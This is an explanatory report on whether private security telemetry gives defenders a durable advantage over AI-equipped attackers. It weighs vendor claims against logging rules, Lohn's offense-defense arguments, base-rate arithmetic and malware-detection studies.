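# Does proprietary telemetry give defenders a durable edge over AI-equipped attackers?

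## What is security telemetry, and who holds it?

Security staff use the word telemetry for the records that computers keep of their own activity. A laptop records which programs start and under whose account, a mail server records who wrote to whom, and a firewall records which outside addresses a machine contacted. The word also covers performance measurements such as processor load. Much telemetry is proprietary, meaning its holder keeps it private. The holder may be the organisation that runs the machines or a security vendor that gathers records from many customers.

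Vendors argue that AI trained on private records, or able to consult them, should give defenders an advantage that attackers cannot copy, because attackers do not have the records. In *4 ways data and AI tip the cybersecurity scales towards the defenders*, the Cisco executive Patel wrote in January 2024 of giving defenders "a data advantage". Judging the argument requires some knowledge of what the records contain and how defenders use them to catch intruders.

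### The records one intrusion leaves

Suppose an intruder buys an employee's stolen password. They log in to the company's network from outside, run a program on a file server and copy a folder of customer files to a machine elsewhere.

The company may have no record of the password theft, for instance if it happened on the employee's home computer. But when the attacker logs in, the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside, records the user's identity, the internet address of the connecting machine and the time. The domain controller, a server that checks passwords for the whole network, also records the logon. Both entries look ordinary because the password was correct, except perhaps for the address or the time.

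When the program starts, the server can write a process-creation record with the program's name, the account that started it and often the full command. Many organisations also run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers. EDR records activity on a machine, sends the record to a vendor, and can block a program or isolate the machine. It would capture the new process and the network connections that followed. If the company has turned on file-access logging, the copying also leaves file-access events on the server. The network equipment keeps a flow record of the transfer, which gives the two addresses and the volume of data but not the content.

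*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, published by a group of national cyber security agencies in May 2025, describes the usual route for these records. Machines send their logs to a central point, and a selection goes on to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which searches and correlates them. The agencies rank EDR records first among the sources worth sending to the SIEM, ahead of network devices and domain controllers, and they discourage "logging for the sake of logging". EDR records also go to the vendor's own cloud. Both routes end at a security operations centre (SOC), the human or automated team that reviews and responds to alerts.

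No single record in this example shows a theft. Employees log in from odd places, administrators run unfamiliar programs, and large transfers leave a company every day. The evidence is the combination of a new address, a new program and a large transfer on one account within an hour or two. Microsoft (2026) also says in its annual Digital Defense Report that some attack patterns stay invisible when analysts read endpoint, identity, cloud and network records separately. Microsoft sells products that combine those records, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it.

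### Three stores of private data

An organisation's own logs are available to its staff and to any contractor it hires to run its security operations centre (SOC). Governments sometimes require organisations to share their logs with others. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), issued by the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, requires a federal agency that suspects a compromise to give its logs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI on request.

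The same rules require agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Detection tools can run on searchable logs immediately, but someone must first restore retrievable logs from an archive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system monitoring* (2025) set a minimum of 12 months for keeping event logs searchable. If an intruder entered 14 months before anyone noticed, the record of the first login may well be gone.

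An organisation's logs don't show what happens on other people's networks, and they also miss a surprising amount of what happens on its own. Vought grades each agency system on a maturity scale. To reach the lowest passing level, an agency must list at least 70% of the system's assets in a central inventory and hold the required logs for at least half of those listed. A system could therefore pass with the required logs for only 35% of its assets. At the top level both figures rise to 95%, so roughly a tenth of the assets could still lack the required logs. Under the previous rules, 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline and cited staff shortages and technical limits, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

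Attackers can exploit differences between a defender's inventory and what is actually on the network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the ability to observe one's own network among nine advantages that writers have claimed for defenders. He contrasts this with a remark by Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team at the time. Joyce said that defenders know the technologies they meant to use, while his team knew the ones actually in use.

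A log can also exist without being useful. In its August 2026 reference design for federal logging, CISA warned that a fully connected source is useless in an incident if the data arrives too late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

EDR vendors hold records from every customer that installs their software. Microsoft says Defender for Endpoint collects file names and sizes, running processes, changes to system settings, network connections and device details from each device. Microsoft keeps this data for 180 days, but customers can query it through the product's threat-hunting tool for only 30. Bitdefender keeps data in its security archive searchable for 90 days by default and stores it for a year or more, depending on the licence.

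Microsoft stores each customer's data separately, and a customer can read only its own, so "pool" is a slightly misleading word. In its 2024 privacy terms, Microsoft reserved the right to share threat intelligence derived from one customer's data with others, once it contained nothing specific to that customer. In its terms for a newer service that watches AI agents, Microsoft says it uses patterns seen across many customers to improve detection. So only the vendor can learn from the whole collection, and its customers benefit through better detectors without seeing the underlying records.

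The vendor gets EDR records only from machines that run its software, and routers, printers and much industrial equipment usually do not. It also lacks context that the customer has, such as whether the employee in the example was travelling that week.

**An AI company's usage records** can include the requests people send to its model over the internet, the model's responses and the account behind them. These records may cover a stage of an attack that the victim and its vendor never see, such as an intruder preparing a program days before it reaches the victim's server. The AI company's staff can read the records, but the victim ordinarily learns what is in them only if the company decides to warn it.

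How long an AI company keeps such records depends on the product and the contract. Security services that monitor a customer's own AI applications offer a rough comparison. Microsoft's cloud protection plan for AI stores prompts and model responses for 30 days, a much shorter period than a year of server logs covers.

Lohn notes that providers can log use and refuse requests, but the number of users may make close review impractical, and a refused user can turn to a less scrupulous provider. Lohn adds that the developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, cannot see how an attacker uses it on private hardware.

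Companies that hold security telemetry often describe it by volume. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported more than 100 trillion security signals a day. A year later, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 165 trillion. Over the same year, the number of new malicious files Microsoft blocked each day rose only slightly, from about 4.5 million (Strazdina, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*) to 4.7 million. The comparison is loose, since Microsoft may have changed how it counts and blocking files is only one use of a signal. But a vendor's event count can rise because it signs up customers or records the same machines in finer detail, and neither necessarily helps it catch more intruders. Similarly, the US government's 2021 logging rules made agencies retain vast quantities of data "without clear utility", according to Vought,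 who rescinded the rules because most agencies found such requirements unworkable or too costly.

### From record to alert

A detector is anything that labels activity or files as malicious or harmless, such as a hand-written rule, a trained model or an AI agent that reads the logs. Building one usually begins with labelled examples, which are past records that analysts have marked as part of an attack or as ordinary work. Labels are much scarcer than records because someone has to investigate before assigning one. They are scarcest for the attacks that defenders most want to detect. Lohn notes that there is always less data about tactics that attackers have only just developed or that nobody has yet identified.

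An analyst may use the examples to write a rule, such as one that flags any login from a country where the company has no staff. Engineers may instead train a model, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. The model gives each new event a score, say between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold set by the SOC or the vendor raises an alert. A person or an AI agent reviews the alert and either dismisses it or responds, for instance by resetting the password or cutting the server off from the network. EDR software can take some of these steps automatically. Help Net Security reports that CISA advises agencies to keep human review for actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences, and to treat an AI system's output as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events.

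A detector makes an error when it flags a harmless event (a false positive) or fails to flag a malicious one (a missed detection). The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and even a tiny rate matters because there are so many harmless events.

Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 100 belong to an intrusion. Its detector catches 95 of the 100 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The SOC then receives 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Raising the alert threshold would cut the false alerts, but the detector would also miss more of the intrusion. To reduce both false alerts and missed events, the detector has to get better at separating malicious from harmless activity, which is the improvement extra telemetry would have to provide.

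A detector can be accessible to outsiders even when the telemetry used to build it is private. An outsider has query access if they can submit samples to the detector and see its verdicts, without seeing its training data or inner workings. Anyone who can get a copy of a commercial security product may have some form of query access.

### What would count as an edge, and against whom

In international relations, the offense-defense balance is the cost or difficulty of attacking successfully compared with that of defending successfully. In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Lohn finds no consensus on which side has the advantage in computer networks, but many writers believe attackers do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the usual reason, that an attacker needs only one exploitable weakness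 while a defender has to secure every entry point.

Lohn shows that the balance can refer to several quantities. One is cost, although published estimates for an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Others are the extent of the damage and difficulty, which includes the inconvenience that defenders put up with. These can change independently. Telemetry that helped a company find intruders in an hour instead of a month might greatly reduce the damage without changing the cost of breaking in. A claim that private data favours defenders is therefore incomplete without a stated measure. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and prefers to ask which way a new technology shifts the existing balance.

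The answer will also vary with the attacker. "AI-equipped attacker" covers a petty criminal who asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, a ransomware gang that uses a model to find weak points faster, and a state whose AI agents carry out long stretches of an operation on their own. States already had skilled teams and their own infrastructure. For less capable attackers, AI may matter most by reducing the money and expertise needed for a sophisticated operation, an effect the National Academies describes.

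Attacks at the autonomous end of this range are recent. Microsoft (2026) describes an espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI helped to orchestrate, followed by autonomous attacks on real targets in July 2026, including the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. In between, two leading models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. That network had no defenders, so the test does not show whether a SOC reading the telemetry would have caught them. Microsoft adds that there is still little AI-orchestrated activity, and that people still direct most of the complex intrusions it observes.

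## Why would private data favour defenders, and who says so?

A company knows more about its own computers than an attacker who has just broken into them. Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, argued in a March 2024 interview with Cybersecurity Dive that this difference favours defenders. A defender can train a general AI model further (fine-tune it) on the organisation's own records and expertise to fit that one environment. An attacker who wants to hit many targets has no such records and has to keep their model generic. Venables added that an attacker who held all of an organisation's data would already have won and would not need to attack.

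That last remark fits a spy, who wants the data itself, better than it fits an extortionist. A ransomware gang that obtained a hospital's logs would know more about how to disable its systems, but would still have to disable them before anyone paid. So a defender's telemetry can be useful to attackers who have not yet achieved their goal.

Venables expected defenders to gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. He would first look for more productive security teams, wider monitoring with the same staff and tools, and quicker fixes for known threats. Later, he would look for fewer attacks and incidents. The early signs would not show whether defenders were pulling ahead or only keeping pace, because AI can make attackers more productive too.

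### The companies that hold the data

Venables was talking about one organisation's own records. A month earlier, Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) had proposed that defenders pool their datasets so that they have better models than attackers. Google reasoned that a model's performance depends largely on the quantity and quality of its training data, and that security companies, technology platforms, businesses and governments hold a great deal of security data. Google acknowledged that a few sophisticated attackers might have private datasets as good as those of any single company that builds defensive models, but thought that none could match the defenders' combined data.

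Google called this advantage "tenuous" and "fragile". Some attackers will have better models than some defenders, and attackers can steal or subvert a defender's model. In an appendix, Google conceded that defenders may lack strong arrangements for sharing data. This matters because Google compared each attacker with all defenders together, whereas a company under attack has only its own data and whatever its vendors know. Google also wanted governments to publish useful datasets, but attackers could download those too, so defenders would gain an edge from them only by using them better.

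Google also argues that an AI system that acts as a competent security expert would help defenders more than attackers, because every attacker has at least some skill, while tens of thousands of small organisations know little or nothing about security. This may well be right, but the argument does not depend on private data, so evidence for it would not show that telemetry gives anyone an edge.

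Google sounded more confident by July 2026. In *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*, deSouza (2026), the head of its security products, wrote of a "decisive defender's advantage". deSouza argued that attackers probe from the outside and have little context even once they get in, while defenders see everything from the inside, including where each asset is, how each application behaves and which team owns it. deSouza added that AI can now combine this information, which used to be scattered across separate security tools.

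Few organisations have a view as complete as the one deSouza describes. The US federal logging rules, for example, let a system pass even if most of its assets lack the required logs. deSouza himself warns about employees who download models and run AI agents without the IT department's knowledge, and those agents would be missing from the defender's data.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) says its software produces trillions of events a day, but that volume alone does not make a model accurate. It places more value on 15 years of incident records in which its analysts confirmed what an attack was, how it worked and what stopped it. Such labels are scarce, so this is a better argument than a count of signals. George Kurtz, the chief executive, said that the company's "data moat" and its researchers together give defenders an unprecedented advantage.

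In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) launched SafeMind, a set of security models trained on its customers' telemetry and its own incident records. It built them from Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which attackers can also obtain, so the private data is a large part of what sets SafeMind apart. CrowdStrike reports that SafeMind's detection rate is 29% higher than that of leading general models and open-source alternatives. The announcement does not describe the test, and CrowdStrike compared its whole system, including the software that runs the models, with other developers' models. To measure the telemetry's contribution, CrowdStrike would have to train the same model with and without that data.

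One of the SafeMind models imitates attackers so that the defensive model can practise against it. A thief who copied this offensive model would gain some of what CrowdStrike has learned from its data without stealing any telemetry, so Google's warning about stolen models is especially relevant to it.

The boldest forecast comes from Galina Antova, who runs Kai, a startup that sells autonomous defence. She said in an interview that attackers are ahead now but that defenders could gain a "permanent advantage" in 12 to 18 months (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*). She bases this on progress in frontier models rather than on private data. She also said that many current AI attacks are extremely noisy because the attackers don't bother to hide. Noisy attacks should be easier to find in telemetry, but attackers could become quieter if the noise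 started to make their attacks fail.

All of these speakers work for companies that sell security products. Google, CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell products built on the data they hold, and deSouza's article presents one such product, Google AI Threat Defense. The speakers have seen far more attacks than most outside researchers, but they would have reason to make the claim whether or not it was true.

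They have also made this claim before. According to ITPro's *Big data is 'giving us an edge over hackers'*, Microsoft's chief information security officer said in an earlier press briefing that the scale of the company's data put defenders ahead "for the first time". If that was correct, the advantage did not last, since even Antova thinks attackers lead today.

Vendors sometimes make the same claim about AI companies rather than attackers. Investors have worried that companies such as OpenAI will take over the security business. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that Kurtz answered on an earnings call that CrowdStrike has real-time data that AI labs lack. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, similarly told investors that general language models cannot draw on his company's proprietary data, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO*. Both may be right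 about their competitors, but an AI lab that wants to sell endpoint security has to match CrowdStrike's product across thousands of customers, while an attacker only has to get past it at one of them.

Not everyone in the industry agreed with Venables in 2024. Chris Betz, his counterpart at Amazon's cloud business, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say which side generative AI would favour. Kelly Shortridge, an engineer at the cloud company Fastly, had doubted in 2023 that generative AI had much use in security, which looks mistaken now. Shortridge also argued, more convincingly in hindsight, that defenders can gain a lot by designing systems that withstand and recover from attacks, which requires no data advantage.

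### Eighteen arguments about attack and defence

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the question with UK government funding and had no product to sell. He collected nine arguments from the literature for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each. The two columns below are separate lists, so the arguments in a row are not paired.

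| Arguments that defenders have the advantage | Arguments that attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|
| They design and configure the network | They need only one success |
| They can limit damage with backups and manual fallbacks | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose their goal |
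| Attackers must get through every layer of defence | Their targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and can share findings | Defenders have to keep systems running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation | Developers repeat the same flaws in many systems |
| Most attacks are illegitimate | Many systems depend on the same few components |

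The argument from private data draws on three of the defensive arguments in the table: observing the network, running models next to the data, and sharing findings. The table does not list it separately.

Defenders can record almost anything on their own machines without needing to hide it. But organisations discard a lot of potentially useful data because it would overwhelm their analysts. Lohn expects AI to help by reading more of it and by connecting events that different people would otherwise look at separately. It could also give small organisations the round-the-clock monitoring that only large ones can afford now. He adds that computers have long been able to take in more data than people can, but haven't always made sense of it.

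Attackers can learn about a network too. Rob Joyce said that his National Security Agency team came to know its targets' networks so well by spending the time to learn them. If so, a patient attacker can overcome the lack of context that deSouza treats as lasting. AI could shorten the time this takes. Lohn points out that an AI agent with expert knowledge of, say, an industrial control system might help an attacker more than the defender, because the defender probably understands the system already.

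Detection also has limits. Signal detection theory, a branch of mathematics, describes when an observer can tell a signal from the ordinary variation around it. Below some threshold, even a perfect analysis of the available records will not reliably reveal an intruder. Additional kinds of records can lower the threshold, which favours collecting more telemetry. The limit also constrains attackers, who have to hold back to stay below it.

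The argument about computing power is less familiar. A defender can connect a powerful computer to the network and give a large model all the data it needs. An intruder has to run a model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a computer elsewhere, and defenders might notice either. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software on the victim's network. The defender can easily scan it for flaws, but an attacker who scans it there or sends it elsewhere for scanning risks detection. In such cases defenders can use better models than attackers can and give them better information.

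This advantage exists only inside the defender's network. An attacker can search open-source software for flaws on their own hardware, with as large a model as they can afford, and the victim's telemetry will not record it. Inside the network, hiding in a running process is a different task from finding what is hidden there, so the side with the larger model does not necessarily win. Lohn thinks researchers will have to compare the two sides task by task.

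Sharing helps defenders because there are so many of them. When one organisation discovers a new attack, its vendor can often send a detection rule to all the others automatically. Attackers also share tools and techniques, but defenders watch their forums and adapt. Lohn notes that attackers are frequent targets of state espionage, so the security software on their computers may be unusually good at discovering new techniques, which helps everyone else. He expects AI defenders to keep benefiting from sharing, while attackers who share will still risk tipping off defenders. That risk matters less for some flaws, particularly in hardware, because defenders may be unable to fix them quickly even when they know about them.

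Google's proposal to pool data would probably produce better models, but it might also lead more defenders to depend on the same ones. A weakness in a shared model would then expose all of its users at once. Accidental errors spread in the same way. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors.

On the other side, Lohn uses an example to show how attackers benefit from needing only one success. A weak attacking AI thinks of a thousand possible methods, and a much stronger defending AI has anticipated a million. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in.

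This is a demanding requirement. Suppose the attacker's thousand methods are a random sample of all those that could work, and the defender has already blocked 99.9% of the total. The chance that the defender has blocked all thousand is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker finds an opening nearly two times in three. If the defender had blocked 99.99%, the attacker would still find one about one time in ten.

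Lohn also describes a case that is much better for defenders, in which the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more. The attacker then needs an equally capable AI. An attack may also require several new methods in a row, and each failed attempt could reveal one of them. The value of telemetry depends heavily on which case is closer to reality, because records of past attacks help little against new methods.

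Attackers may have private data of their own. Lohn suggests that governments could use classified data and tools to keep a lead in AI for cyber operations, especially offensive ones, without leading in AI generally. An attacker might also not need real records. AI systems learned chess and Go by playing against themselves, and Lohn thinks they could similarly learn from simulated attacks and defences. He is unsure how easy such data would be to make or how useful it would be. If it were nearly as good as real telemetry, the vendors' collections would lose much of their value.

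Lohn concludes that AI will not consistently favour attack or defence, because it will help attackers in some areas and defenders in others. His analysis is therefore more useful for finding the weak points in the vendors' argument than for predicting who will win.

### A forecast that changes over time

In its 2026 assessment, the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can help attackers do work such as finding a flaw or writing a deceptive message in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them, and these tasks are harder to speed up.

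The National Academies thinks the advantage could move to defenders in the long term. Most organisations now assess their security only from time to time. With AI, they could continuously look for flaws, fix them, watch for intruders and respond, using the same up-to-date picture of their systems throughout. This would work better the more clearly defenders can see their own infrastructure, and attackers would find the advantage hard to copy. The argument is close to deSouza's, but the National Academies does not sell security products.

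But deSouza says defenders have the advantage now, while the National Academies makes it conditional on sustained investment and coordination and gives no date. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that Paul England, a co-author of the National Academies assessment and former Microsoft engineer, called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" and said the main task is to shorten the time until then. The assessment is expert judgement rather than measurement. The National Academies says no widely accepted method exists for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend, which makes it hard to tell when the balance has shifted.

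*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view by reviewing benchmarks and published research and surveying experts. It found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders' use was limited, especially for fixing flaws and deploying the fixes. The experts expected AI to keep favouring attackers, but by a gradually shrinking margin. Two of the paper's eight authors work at Google, so not everyone there shares deSouza's confidence.

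### Five conditions for a durable edge

Private telemetry gives defenders an edge only if five conditions hold, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

1. The data must improve detection and stay fresh. The improvement has to go beyond what defenders could achieve with the same model and public data, and it has to survive changes in how attackers and ordinary users behave. Engineers call the loss of accuracy from such changes concept drift.
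2. Attackers must be unable to get round detectors without the data. An attacker with query access may learn enough from a detector's verdicts. Changing malicious activity so that an existing detector labels it harmless is known as evasion.
3. Attackers must be unable to corrupt the data. Much telemetry records what attackers do, so they have some influence over what it contains. Poisoning means corrupting the data that a detector learns from or reads, so that its later judgements are wrong.
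4. The data must cover the places where attacks happen. Routers, for example, usually fall outside EDR records.
5. Defenders must act on the data in time. An accurate alert prevents little damage if the SOC reads it after the intruder has left with the files.

All five conditions must hold for defenders to stop an intrusion. If each held independently for nine intrusions in ten, defenders would stop only about 59% of intrusions (0.9^5). The real figure could be lower, because attackers would choose methods that exploit the weakest condition.

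A durable edge requires all five conditions to keep holding as attackers' AI improves. Catching today's attackers is weak evidence that they will, particularly if many of those attackers are as careless as Antova describes. Better evidence would be tests showing that private data still helps defenders against attackers with a stronger model, more time to adapt, or both.

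## How much does more data improve detection, and how fast does it go stale?

A detector can catch most of an intrusion and still produce so many false alerts that the real ones are hard to find, as the earlier example of 10 million events showed. Private data therefore has to help the detector avoid false alerts as well as recognise attacks.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

A smaller company might record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 99% of the malicious events, or about 10 a day. The share of events that are malicious is the base rate, and ignoring it when judging a detector is the base-rate fallacy.

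The next table keeps everything in the example the same except the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

For half its alerts to be real, the detector can flag only one in every 100,000 harmless events. Catching more malicious events hardly helps, because raising the share it catches from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert every ten days.

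Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with a million records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of the alerts would be real if the detector caught every malicious record, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

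An AI agent that reviews alerts won't get bored, so a SOC that uses one may be able to tolerate more false alerts than Axelsson allowed. But the agent can also misclassify alerts. If it confirms 1% of the 1,000 false alerts, ten remain, and if it dismisses real alerts, the SOC misses those attacks.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more records, because intrusions would probably not increase at the same rate. If the company in the example switched on more detailed logging and recorded ten million events, the same detector would raise 10,000 false alerts. This slightly overstates the problem, since detailed logs would also record more of each intrusion, but the extra events only help if they make malicious and harmless activity easier to tell apart.

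A different kind of record can provide the hundredfold improvement the company needs. Suppose the company checks each flagged login against its staff's travel bookings, and this clears 99% of the false alerts. The combined false positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. But the bookings help only with false alerts caused by travel. If the detector mostly flags people who work from home through an unusual internet provider, the bookings will clear few of them.

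The company could also judge whole accounts instead of single events. If it has 5,000 accounts and an intruder controls one, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts each day raises about five false alerts and one true alert. A rate that low is harder to achieve for accounts than for events, because each account produces about 200 events a day and any of them might look odd. But the detector can combine evidence from everything an account did that day.

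A detector can have high published accuracy and still be far from the error rates a SOC needs. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a new model that reads a file's raw bytes and labels 98.35% of test files correctly. Its false positive rate is 1.94%, so it would wrongly flag about 19,400 of every million harmless files. A company sees fewer new files than log events, but more than half of the test files were malicious, a far higher share than most companies encounter.

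The mix of files in a test can even raise a detector's accuracy as the detector becomes less useful. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) rebuilt 12 detectors for Android malware (malicious software) and tested them on apps from 2011 to 2020. When half the apps in both the training and test sets were malicious, one detector, Drebin, had an accuracy of 91.7% and an F1 score of 0.918. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of malware caught. With a more realistic 10% of apps malicious, Drebin's accuracy rose to 94.8%, but its F1 score fell to 0.722. The F1 scores of the other 11 detectors fell too. A detector that called every app harmless would have been 90% accurate on the same test.

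### What private data adds

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for the vendors' claim. It uses a security vendor's recordings of programs on its customers' Windows computers, which outside researchers rarely get. The recordings cover about 25,000 harmless and 900 malicious programs in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The vendor's earlier checks had failed to classify any of these programs, so they were hard cases.

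Researchers without such data usually run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and record what it does. Kaya and colleagues collected sandbox recordings from the same period through VirusTotal, a service that shares reports on suspicious files. They trained the same kinds of model on each source, using only programs that appeared before April 2018. They then tested the models on later programs and measured how much malware each one caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

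Models trained and tested on sandbox recordings caught about 95% of malware. On customers' computers, the best sandbox-trained models caught about 17%, while the best models trained on the vendor's private recordings caught about 49%, nearly three times as much.

This gain did not come from more data, since the vendor's data contained only about 500 malicious programs for training, compared with 46,400 in the larger sandbox collection. Combining recordings from two sandboxes barely helped, and the best result was 17.5%. Kaya and colleagues found that related malicious programs behave much the same in a sandbox, while a single program can behave quite differently on two customers' computers. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so the models learned to associate short recordings with malware, a pattern that did not hold outside the sandbox.

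A 1% false positive rate is more workable here than in the earlier example because about one in 20 of the programs in this test was malicious. At that base rate, the better models would raise roughly 200 true alerts and 80 false ones. A vendor can make a mediocre detector useful by first removing the easy cases with simpler checks.

The researchers also varied how many recordings they used for each program. The table shows the results for their best type of model, trained on the vendor's data.

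| Recordings per program | Malware caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 49.5% |
| 16 | 49.9% |

Going from one recording to four added 6.5 percentage points, but going from four to sixteen added only 0.4. A vendor that sees the same program on thousands of computers may therefore learn little from most of them. The experiment did not vary the number of different programs, which might have mattered more.

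The data is old, from 2018, and it included so little malware that the researchers used the test set to choose their best models, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high. I would still give this comparison more weight than a vendor's count of signals, because it changes the data while keeping the type of model the same.

The share of malware in the training data matters too. In the Android experiment, every training set held 16,000 apps, so adding malware meant removing harmless apps. When half the test apps were malicious, raising the malware in Drebin's training set from 1,600 apps to 8,000 lifted its F1 score from 0.791 to 0.918. When only 10% of the test apps were malicious, the same change lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.650, and ten of the 12 detectors did worse. A detector trained on half malware probably overestimates how common malware is.

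Companies that hold telemetry have an advantage in data on harmless activity. Anyone can download large collections of malware, but few people outside the vendors have records of ordinary work at thousands of organisations. *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* (2017) suggested that harmless programs are harder to learn than malicious ones because their behaviour varies more. If so, the records of ordinary work may be the part of a vendor's data that outsiders would find hardest to replace.

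Large collections can also help with rare attacks. In the 2017 study, almost 70% of the malware the detector missed belonged to families (groups of related malicious programs) with fewer than 100 training samples. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found that more samples per family generally raised accuracy, but that having more families made the task harder. A vendor with many customers will probably collect 100 samples of a new family sooner than a vendor with few, but it will also have more families to tell apart.

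Other methods reduce the need for samples. *MalMixer* (2024) sorts malware into families using labels for only 1% of its data. Its accuracy is adequate, though its developers acknowledge that a model with all the labels would do better. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) addresses new malware campaigns, where defenders may have only a handful of samples. It generates artificial examples inside a trained detector's internal representation of files, and training on them improved detection of variants the detector had not seen. If such methods keep improving, a vendor's head start in collecting samples will be worth less.

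Accuracy on ordinary malware may also understate the value of data. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector with several stages and trained the later stages only on files the earlier ones could not settle. This reduced detection only marginally but made the system easier to fool with deliberately altered malware. A company that measured only its detection rate might conclude it could safely discard the extra data.

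### How quickly detectors go stale

Kaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which concept drift cut a malware detector's performance by more than 50% in two years. They also warn that many studies overestimated accuracy because they trained detectors on programs newer than some of the test programs, whereas a detector in use can't be trained on future malware.

Individual malicious programs disappear much faster than that. In the vendor's data, 67% of the recordings of an average malicious program came from the first 24 hours after it appeared. A detector that recognises only exact copies would soon have little left to detect, so the useful patterns to learn are those that carry over to the next variant.

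Retraining can restore some of the lost accuracy. *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026) compared a model trained once with one that kept learning. Both used measurements of each program's use of computing resources, and the test covered data from the second year onwards. The updated model was about 65% accurate when it received labels for about half of the malware, and about 75% accurate with labels for about 90%. It beat the fixed model even with labels for less than a quarter.

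But the experiment withheld labels at random, whereas a real SOC is most likely to miss the stealthiest attacks. A detector retrained on the SOC's labels would learn mostly from attacks that defenders already know how to catch, and might learn to treat the missed ones as harmless. Retraining could therefore help less in practice than the experiment suggests.

Labels also arrive late. For each training program, Kaya and colleagues looked for a label that was available on VirusTotal before April 2018. They found one for every sandbox program, but for only about 24% of the programs on customers' computers. A vendor can pay its own analysts to label the rest, which supports CrowdStrike's emphasis on confirmed incidents. Because of the delay, the newest private data, which should suffer least from drift, is also the least likely to have labels.

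Because of drift, a vendor probably depends more on its last few months of data than on older records to recognise current malware, though fifteen years of incident records may still teach a model how intruders tend to behave. An attacker who stole the whole collection would have a copy that started to age immediately. The vendor could therefore keep its edge even if its old data leaked, provided that it kept its customers and its analysts kept up with the labelling.

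Detectors also fail for reasons other than drift. In the 2017 study, drift explained 11% of the missed malware, far less than the shortage of samples did. The sandbox-trained models in Kaya and colleagues' tests failed immediately on customers' computers, before they had time to go stale. A detector may therefore do better with older data from the kind of computers it protects than with fresh data from elsewhere.

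### Private data or a better model?

Attackers can often use the same general AI models as defenders. If most of the improvement in detection comes from better models, defenders may still gain a lot from AI, but less of that gain will come from private telemetry.

In Kaya and colleagues' tests, changing the data improved detection more than changing the model or the training methods. They tried three types of model, and switching from sandbox recordings to the vendor's recordings raised detection by 30 to 33 percentage points for each one. With the vendor's recordings, the best and worst types differed by about seven points, and the simplest type did best. Better training methods then raised the top result from 49% to 52%.

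In other cases a better method achieved more. The detector in the 2017 study needed only 20% of the training data to match the false positive rate that an older method reached with all of it. *Bytes to Threats* compared its model with an earlier one, AvastNet, on the same files. The new model wrongly flagged 253 harmless files, while AvastNet flagged 320. That reduction of about a fifth is useful, but well short of the hundredfold reduction in the base-rate example.

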